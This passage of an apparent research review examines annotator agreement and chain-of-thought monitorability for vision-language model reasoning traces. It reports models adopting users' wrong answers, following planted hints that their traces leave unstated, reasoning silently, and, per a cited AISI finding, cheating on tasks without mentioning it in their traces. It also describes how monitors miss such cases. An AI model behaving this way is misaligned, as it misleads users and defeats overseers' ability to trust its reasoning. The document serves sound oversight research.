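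The high agreement about traces may be largely due to the final answers. The annotators knew both the correct answer and the one the user had insisted on. The model nearly always adopted the user's answer in both the trace and the final answer, or in neither, so someone could have labelled most traces correctly just by checking the final answer. The result doesn't show how well people would agree about the reasoning when the final answer doesn't indicate the label. The annotators had also helped to design the study, so they probably understood the definitions better than outsiders would.

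### Four readers and a set of chest X-rays

Medical experts can disagree a great deal about explanations in their own field. In *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*, Moll, Graf and colleagues (2026) asked six VLMs questions about chest X-rays and made controlled changes to the text and images, including adding cues. They scored the models' explanations for clinical fidelity, causal attribution and confidence, then compared their evaluator's scores with those of four radiologists.

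Kendall's tau-b measures agreement by comparing how two raters order pairs of items. It is 1 if they order every pair the same way and 0 if their rankings are unrelated. Between the evaluator and the radiologists, tau-b was 0.670 for attribution, 0.387 for fidelity and 0.091 for confidence. If there were no ties, these values would mean that the two rankings agreed on about 84%, 69% and 55% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

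All three correlations fell within the range that Moll and colleagues observed between radiologists. For confidence, however, the correlation was only 0.091, so the range must extend at least that low, and some radiologists' ratings were almost unrelated to each other's. The evaluator can match that level of agreement without measuring anything useful, and Moll and colleagues advise caution about this criterion.

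These differences affect how far to trust the study's comparisons between models. Annotators agreed most on attribution, where proprietary models scored 25.0% and open-source models 1.4%. The gap in fidelity is much smaller, 36.1% against 31.7%, and annotators rated fidelity less consistently.

### The missing figure for VISTA

Ye and colleagues give no agreement coefficient for the labels that compare VISTA with an ordinary VLM, so readers can't tell how many of the 60 final labels came from the specialist who resolved disagreements, or whether the annotators disagreed more about one system than the other. In the final labels, 23 of VISTA's 30 traces and 13 of the VLM's 30 were judged not to rely on spurious attributes. Suppose the annotators agreed on 26 traces from each system, as in the worked example, and the specialist decided the remaining eight. If all eight decisions had favoured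 VISTA and a different specialist had reversed them, the totals would have been 19 and 17. That is the worst case, and a careful specialist would probably not produce it, but readers can't rule it out from the published totals.

Publishing both original labels for every trace would solve the problem. If different pairs from the pool of four annotators labelled different questions, Fleiss' kappa or Krippendorff's alpha would be a suitable summary. Agreement should also appear separately for each system, since the systems' traces look so different.

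### Mixed signals and vague categories

A trace often contains evidence for more than one label. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026) studied how much this contributes to disagreement between annotators. The models were text-only and had to decide whether a conclusion followed from a premise. Two annotators read 34 traces from a reasoning-trained Qwen3 model and 34 from its instruction-tuned counterpart. They labelled the overall style of each trace as formal, everyday, undetermined or mixed.

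Agreement between annotators was poor, with a kappa of 0.29 for the reasoning-trained model's traces and 0.15 for the other model's. Most disagreements were between "formal" and "mixed". In another case, one annotator labelled a trace "everyday" and the other labelled it "mixed". The premise was that you ought to recycle a plastic bottle, and the conclusion was that you ought to recycle it or incinerate it at home. The trace included the logical rule that "P" implies "P or Q", but the model rejected the conclusion, partly because burning plastic is harmful. Both labels were reasonable, because the instructions didn't specify how much formal logic makes an everyday argument mixed.

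The annotators had also recorded whether each trace explicitly used logical language, appealed to everyday interpretation, or expressed uncertainty. Ozeki and colleagues rebuilt the overall label from these simpler labels by a fixed rule. Logical language alone made a trace formal, everyday language alone made it everyday, both together made it a conflict, and all other traces were undetermined. Kappa rose to 0.48 for the reasoning-trained model but only to 0.19 for the instruction-tuned one.

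They conclude that the annotators mostly noticed the same signals in the first model's traces but combined them differently, whereas the second model's traces were more implicit and ambiguous. This is plausible, but the samples are small. Islam and colleagues' intervals extended about 0.16 either side of kappa with around 60 traces, so intervals for 34 traces would probably extend more than 0.2 either side. The rise from 0.29 to 0.48 could be partly due to chance.

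A study of spurious attributes could use the same approach. For the bus trace, annotators would separately record whether it mentions other people, whether it presents them as a reason for the answer, and whether it gives any other reason. A published rule would then determine the overall label. If two annotators still disagreed, researchers could see whether the annotators had read the trace differently or preferred a different rule.

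### Questions the text can't answer

Annotators still disagree about some traces when the categories are clear, because the label depends on information that the trace doesn't contain. Suppose a user insists that a clock shows a quarter past three, and the model writes, "Looking again, the short hand may be closer to the three." This could be a new reading of the image, an expression of doubt or a response to the user's belief. An annotator has to guess what prompted the sentence to decide where the reasoning began to shift toward the user's answer.

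Annotators can also reasonably disagree about whether the crowd influenced a trace's description of the man's posture. *Multi-Label Agreement* distinguishes this kind of natural ambiguity, where different labels are defensible, from annotation error.

Researchers can raise agreement by adopting a stricter rule, such as having annotators answer "yes" whenever the trace mentions the attribute. But the labels would then no longer measure whether the attribute influenced the model's answer.

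### What discussion can fix

Annotators can often agree more after calibration, in which they discuss their disagreements and settle on common definitions. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang et al., 2026) measured agreement before and after such a discussion. Its annotators labelled attribution results for text-only models' errors, in the form of token scores and graphs of internal influence, not reasoning traces.

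Two annotators first decided whether the token scores explained an error, only the graph did, or neither did. For the explained errors, they then decided whether the model had given too little weight to relevant tokens, too much to irrelevant ones, or both.

| Question and benchmark | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| What explains the error? Instruction following | 71.4% of 21 | not measured |
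| What explains the error? Mathematics | 50.0% of 16 | not measured |
| What explains the error? Coding | 47.4% of 19 | 88.2% of 34 |
| Which tokens had the wrong weight? Instruction following | 38.9% of 18 | not measured |
| Which tokens had the wrong weight? Mathematics | 40.0% of 5 | not measured |
| Which tokens had the wrong weight? Coding | 58.3% of 12 | 83.3% of 24 |

The improvement on the first coding question is large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance. The improvement on the second is less certain because the 95% intervals overlap considerably (32% to 81% before the discussion and 64% to 93% after).

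The annotators probably didn't just remember cases they had discussed. The coding benchmark supplied about 53 usable errors, which matches the 19 cases from before the discussion plus the 34 from after it, so the second set seems to have been new. But the new cases may have been easier. Tan and colleagues also report agreement only as percentages. The token scores alone explained most of the coding errors, so two annotators could have agreed fairly often by choosing that explanation by default.

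Calibration discussions work best for disagreements about definitions. Two annotators could settle in a few minutes whether "there are several people" counts as a mention of the crowd. If they instead agreed to assume that every crowd near a bus had influenced the answer, their kappa would rise just as much, but they would have no new evidence about the model. Researchers should therefore publish the rules annotators agree on and test them with annotators who weren't part of the discussion.

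### Comparing people with LLM judges

Most large studies use human labels to check an LLM judge, which then labels the remaining traces. A fair check compares the judge with individual annotators, just as it compares the annotators with each other. By that standard, Islam and colleagues' judges agreed with the three annotators about as well as a fourth person would have. The judges' kappa with the annotators' majority vote was 0.93 for traces, but a majority vote is easier to match than one person's labels because it removes many individual mistakes.

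This also matters for Rahimiakbar and colleagues' judge, which matched the final human labels on 54 of 55 judgements about image cues (98%) and all 58 about text cues. These rates can't be compared directly with the two annotators' agreement with each other, which was 86.4% for image cues and 91.2% for text cues, because whenever two people disagree on a yes-or-no label, one of them must match the final label. If the final review changed no labels on which the annotators had agreed, they matched the final labels on average about 93% of the time for image cues and 96% for text cues, which leaves the judge only a few points ahead.

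The judge's figures also cover 11 fewer image judgements and 10 fewer text judgements than the human figures. If the missing judgements were harder than average, the judge's results would look better than they should. The human labels have weaknesses too, since the exact image was unavailable for 10 of the audited responses and three of the final positive labels had no supporting quotation from the trace.

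It also matters whether people label the traces before they know the judge's verdict, as Islam and colleagues' annotators did. In Tan and colleagues' study, four language models proposed the first wrong token in each response. People then checked the proposals on which at least two models roughly agreed, and approved 86% to 97% of them, depending on the benchmark. Such approval is weaker evidence than independent agreement, because annotators can easily accept a reasonable suggestion even when they would have chosen something else.

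A validated panel of judges can include an unreliable one. Islam and colleagues used GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their main judges and Gemini 3 Flash to break ties. For one analysis, all three labelled the same traces. On average, the main judges found that GPT-5.4-Mini gave in 42.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave in 46.0% of the time, while Gemini's labels put the rates at 70.1% and 31.1%. A study using only Gemini would have concluded that GPT-5.4-Mini gave in more than twice as often as Claude, although the other two judges rated them about equal.

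Like people, the judges also disagreed about where traces began to give in. The two main judges differed on at least one of the three labels in 23.2% of single-turn responses. They differed on whether the trace gave in for 8.0% of responses and on whether the answer did for 4.0%, so in at least 11% their only disagreement was about where the trace began to give in.

### Inherited errors

A judge that closely matches human annotators will reproduce their mistakes. Suppose annotators label 100 traces for whether the crowd affected the answer, and 20 of their agreed labels are wrong because they treated every mention of the crowd as an influence. A judge that matches 97 of the 100 labels is right about between 77 and 83 traces. A judge that was right about all 100 would match only 80 labels, so researchers who chose between the two by their agreement with annotators would pick the less accurate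 one.

The problem grows when the judge labels thousands of traces. Occasional mistakes in both directions partly cancel out in an average, but a shared misunderstanding shifts every result the same way. Kappa can't reveal a shared misunderstanding, because it counts two identical mistakes as agreement. Adding more annotators or judges with the same instructions is unlikely to help, since they would tend to make the same mistake. To find it, researchers need evidence from outside the trace, such as whether the model's answer changes when they remove the crowd from the picture.

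## Can a reader tell from the trace what drove the answer?

Annotators' labels are reliable when the annotators agree with each other, and valid if they also match what they are supposed to measure. To check whether labels about what influenced an answer are valid, researchers have to compare them with the results of an experiment on the model.

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) ran this kind of check on people who read traces from text-only models.

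### Eighty readers and fifty questions

The traces came from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solving school arithmetic problems that they always got right. Levy and colleagues chose a sentence in a trace, deleted one earlier sentence, and had the model write the chosen sentence again. They turned off the randomness in the model's output, so only the deletion could make a difference. Another language model then rated how similar the old and new sentences were, on a scale up to 10. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or lower as a change and 8 or higher as no change, and left out the rest.

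In each question, participants saw the problem, the trace up to a target sentence, and four marked sentences from earlier in the trace. Only one of the four changed the target sentence when deleted, and participants had to identify it. As a hint, they saw how the changed version of the target sentence began. All 80 participants were native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree, and the best performers earned a bonus.

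Participants were right 29.0% of the time on average, when guessing would have given 25%. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. People with a scientific or technical background did no better than others, and neither did people who already knew about reasoning traces. Spending longer on a question didn't help either.

The participants weren't simply guessing, though. On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, which would almost never happen by chance. That shared choice was correct on only 40% of the 25 questions, or ten of them. (The paper's abstract puts the figure at 42%, but no whole number of correct answers out of 25 gives that percentage.)

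The most popular choice was correct on 20 of the 50 questions (40%). Random guessing would do at least that well only about 1.4% of the time, so pooling people's judgements helped a little. There was a clear consensus on half the questions, but most of those consensus answers were wrong, and measuring agreement alone would not have revealed this.

The average also combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is below chance. Each model had only about 25 questions, so the particular questions may explain some of the gap. Still, people who can interpret one model's traces may not be able to interpret another's.

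### What a deleted sentence shows

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is the filler sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Deleting it led the model to begin its explanation differently. The natural choice is an earlier sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting that sentence made little difference, probably because the model could still get the number from the problem itself.

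Participants who chose the restatement may therefore have been right that the model used it. A deletion test identifies only sentences the model needs, and when the same information appears twice, deleting either copy may have no effect. The test also measured changes in one later sentence, not the final answer, and a model that explains the sprints in a different order can still arrive at 540 metres.

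For these reasons, the 29% doesn't carry over directly to annotators who read about the man at the bus. Their task is easier in some ways, because they know which attribute to look for and have a good idea of how a crowd might mislead someone. Levy and colleagues' participants had to compare four sentences, some of them filler, and work out which one's removal would affect a model most. But those participants knew that one of the four was correct, while the crowd may have changed the answer without leaving any sentence for an annotator to find.

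The study also covers only two models and simple arithmetic, with no images. But it shows that educated, motivated readers can share an interpretation of a trace that is mostly wrong about what effect the text had.

### Two ways to monitor for a hint

The closest test for VLMs used a language model as the reader. *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models* measured *monitorability*, the degree to which a reader of a model's trace can infer a given fact about its behaviour, such as whether a hint changed its answer. The test used geometry problems whose full text was inside the image. The researchers added a written hint that pointed to a wrong answer, for example by attributing that answer to a Stanford professor. The prompt contained no other information about the problem, so any effect of the hint came from text rather than from the picture.

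They kept only problems that a model usually solved without a hint, and sampled ten responses with the hint and ten without. The hint's total effect is

total effect = P(hinted answer | hint present) − P(hinted answer | hint absent)

Most hints had a clear effect. The professor's suggestion had more effect than the same suggestion from the user, and a line of debugging output that only implied the answer had the least.

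A separate model, Qwen3-VL-32B, monitored the traces in two ways. As a "hint monitor", it received the wording of the hint and judged whether the hint had influenced the answer. Its instructions required an explicit mention, so it tested for stated reliance. As a "modality monitor", it was not told about the hint and judged whether the reasoning was based on the image.

The score for both comes from Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, who proposed several ways to evaluate how much traces reveal. It is the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

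score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it does not flag. The full version also allows for cases where the model would have chosen the hinted answer anyway. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is zero.

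The hint monitor scored higher on reasoning-trained models, which mention hints more often, while the modality monitor scored higher on instruction-tuned models, whose short traces often contain visible contradictions. Overall, it was harder to tell whether the text or the image had driven an answer than whether a known hint had.

In one trace, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options, and gave the hinted answer of 90°. The hint monitor classified the model as having ignored the hint, since the hint didn't appear in the trace. The modality monitor correctly classified the answer as not coming from the image.

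The reasoning-trained Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking produced the reverse case. In its trace, the model worked out the correct length from the diagram and confirmed it by a second method, but then gave the professor's wrong answer because the professor had given it. The hint monitor detected this immediately. The modality monitor labeled the response visually grounded because the reasoning kept referring to the diagram.

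### Why a long trace can look grounded

Most of that second trace was grounded. It discussed the circle's radius, the angles and the tangent at length, and most of those statements supported the correct answer. Only a few sentences near the end explained the switch. A monitor that looks for references to the image will find many in such a trace, and can easily miss that they support a different answer from the one the model gave.

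In other traces, the model gives reasons for the hinted answer. If the hint is 90°, for example, the trace might include the claim that two lines in the diagram look perpendicular. Readers will probably take this claim for an observation unless they know about the hint, which gives them reason to doubt it.

The professor example is weaker evidence that long traces hide what drove the answer, because the trace states the reason for the switch. The modality monitor's instructions also covered this case, since they told it to answer that the model had not relied on the image if the final answer contradicted the model's own observations. So a careful person might have avoided the monitor's mistake.

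The researchers checked whether the choice of monitor explained the difficulty. InternVL3-38B did worse than Qwen3-VL-32B as a modality monitor on every model. GPT-5.4-mini scored about the same as Qwen3-VL-32B, but in a smaller test with one kind of hint and two models. None of the three monitors is among the strongest current models, and nobody ran the test with human readers, so it is unclear how much of the difficulty comes from the traces themselves.

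Most hints had a similar influence on answers, and received similar scores from the monitor, whether they appeared in the prompt or in the image. The debugging hints were again an exception. The subtler ones usually had too little effect as text to study, but did change answers when they were in the image. Balasubramanian and colleagues, by contrast, found that models mentioned hints less often when the hints were in the image.

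Annotators who are told the name of a spurious attribute are in the same position as the hint monitor. Ordinary users are closer to the modality monitor, because nobody has told them what may have misled the model. Even if these annotators did well in a study, users might not be able to spot the crowd's influence on their own.

### How much do current models write down?

Readers can only find what a model has written, and recent evidence suggests that the most capable models have less need to write their reasoning down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined two abilities that could make traces less informative: solving problems without written reasoning, and controlling what a trace contains when told to.

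Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training were also better at reasoning without writing out their steps, and some architecture changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its trace. OpenAI calls these two abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their traces as they grow more capable. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence linking better text prediction to better unwritten reasoning.

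These findings are less reassuring than those from earlier in 2026, when OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their traces and called that good news. In OpenAI's tests, control declined with more training after the initial stage, but the newer work found that some training of that kind can increase it.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, similarly reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

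Models can now do much more reasoning without writing it down. According to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. In separate tests, AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat on tasks, and that the models often didn't reason about the cheating in their traces.

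None of this work measured reliance on spurious attributes in photographs. But a person can judge in a few seconds whether a man is getting on or off a bus, so a model with this much capacity for unwritten reasoning may not need to write down any of the steps that matter. What it does write can still affect its answer. In the image-swap experiments, models often followed their own traces even when they could have answered correctly without them.

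Training can also make traces more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards traces for carrying information about the model's output. This stage improved monitorability in three models whose traces had become less informative, and it helped monitors predict unsafe responses by models whose traces had not deteriorated.

Whether this would help with spurious attributes is less clear. The trace "he is positioned to step in, so he is boarding" contains all the information needed to predict the answer. If the crowd led the model to misjudge the man's position, the trace would still receive the reward even though it doesn't mention the crowd.

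### Comparing labels with an experiment

Researchers can check whether labels for spurious attributes are valid by comparing them with the results of a counterfactual test. Suppose annotators read 100 traces and mark those in which they think the crowd affected the answer. The researchers then remove the crowd from each photograph and run the model again, and 40 of the answers change. We assume for now that randomness in the model's output caused none of these changes.

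| | Answer changes without the crowd | Answer stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marked as affected** | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| **Not marked** | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Sensitivity is 15 out of 40, or 37.5%, so the annotators missed most of the answers that depended on the crowd. Specificity is 50 out of 60, or 83%. Precision, the share of marked traces in which the crowd made a difference, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. On the score used for the hint and modality monitors, these annotators would get 0.31, not far above the 0.25 for a coin toss. They judged 65 traces correctly, and someone who marked none would have judged 60 correctly.

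Agreement between annotators would not reveal any of this. Suppose the table shows one annotator's labels, and a second annotator also marks 25 traces, 23 of them the same. Cohen's kappa between the two annotators is then 0.89, which most researchers would consider excellent, but kappa between the first annotator's labels and the experiment is only 0.22.

The low sensitivity could mean that the annotators overlooked evidence in the traces or that the traces contained none. Labeling separately whether each trace mentions the crowd can help distinguish these causes. If 18 of the 40 affected traces mention it, and all 15 correct marks are among those 18, the annotators caught 83% of the cases where the trace contained evidence. The other 22 traces omitted an influence that changed the answer, and training annotators better would do little to help them detect it.

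### Comparing two systems

Labels with known errors can still be used to estimate how often a system relies on an attribute. If *r* is the true share of answers that depend on the crowd, the share that annotators mark will be

marked share = sensitivity × *r* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *r*)

and rearranging this gives

*r* = (marked share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the marked share is 25%, and the formula recovers the correct value of 40%.

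The correction works only with error rates measured on the same system. A second system's answers might also depend on the crowd in 40 of 100 cases, while its traces mention the crowd less often. If annotators marked five of those 40 cases and ten of the other 60, the marked share would be 15%, wrongly suggesting that this system relies on the crowd much less than the first. Applying the first system's sensitivity to the second would give an estimated reliance of −8%, which is impossible.

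The same problem affects any comparison between VISTA and an ordinary VLM, because they write in such different styles.

### Designing a better study

A better study would start by running the instance-level causal test on each photograph that contains a possible spurious attribute. With 50 runs for each version of a photograph, the standard error of the difference between two answer rates can be as high as 10 percentage points, so only differences of around 20 points or more would be distinguishable from noise for a single photograph. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, released a filtering method that makes such estimates less sensitive to examples where noise dominates.

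The researchers would then sort the photographs into those where the attribute clearly changes the answer and those where it clearly doesn't. They could leave out the unclear ones, as Levy and colleagues did with borderline sentences, although this would make the annotators' task easier than it is in practice.

The attribute will still make no difference in some traces from photographs in the first group, so a perfect annotator would leave those unmarked. Comparing how often annotators mark traces from each group would be fairer than counting every unmarked trace in the first group as an error.

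Each annotator would see the photograph, the question, one trace and the name of one attribute, which would sometimes be a decoy. Nothing shown would identify the system that wrote the trace. The decoys need the same causal test as the real attributes, because a feature that seems irrelevant to people may still affect the model.

Annotators would then answer three questions:

1. Does the trace mention this attribute?
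2. Does the trace give it as a reason for the answer?
3. How likely is it that the model would have answered differently without it?

The first two questions are about the text, and annotators should be able to agree on the answers if the terms are clearly defined. The third requires a prediction, which researchers can score against the model's behaviour. If annotators answer the first two reliably but do badly on the third, the study would show that their labels describe the traces adequately but are poor evidence of what the model relied on.

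A second group of annotators should answer the third question after seeing the photograph, the question and the model's answer, but not the trace. People know that crowds suggest boarding, so they may be able to predict many of the model's mistakes without reading its reasoning. The trace has helped only if the first group's predictions are more accurate than the second group's.

Researchers have already used most of these parts in some form, though often with text-only models or with language models in place of annotators.

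| Part of the design | Closest existing use |
|---|---|
| Hide which system wrote the trace | *RECAP*, with anonymous traces in random order |
| Show the image | *RECAP*; Islam and colleagues' checks of their LLM judges used independent labels, another useful precaution |
| Include decoys | *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, where the hint monitor also received the hint with traces written without it |
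| Separate mention from influence | Rahimiakbar and colleagues, who recorded acknowledgment and the chosen answer separately |
| Test each item causally | Levy and colleagues for sentences in a trace; Matton and colleagues for concepts in a question |
| Compare predictions with and without the trace | Hase and Potts, with a language model making the predictions |

Having few examples also makes the estimate imprecise. With 40 affected answers, as in the invented example, the 95% interval for a sensitivity of 37.5% runs from about 24% to 53%. Halving its width would take about 160 affected answers, and comparing two systems would take that many for each. Most of the work would be editing the photographs and checking the edits.
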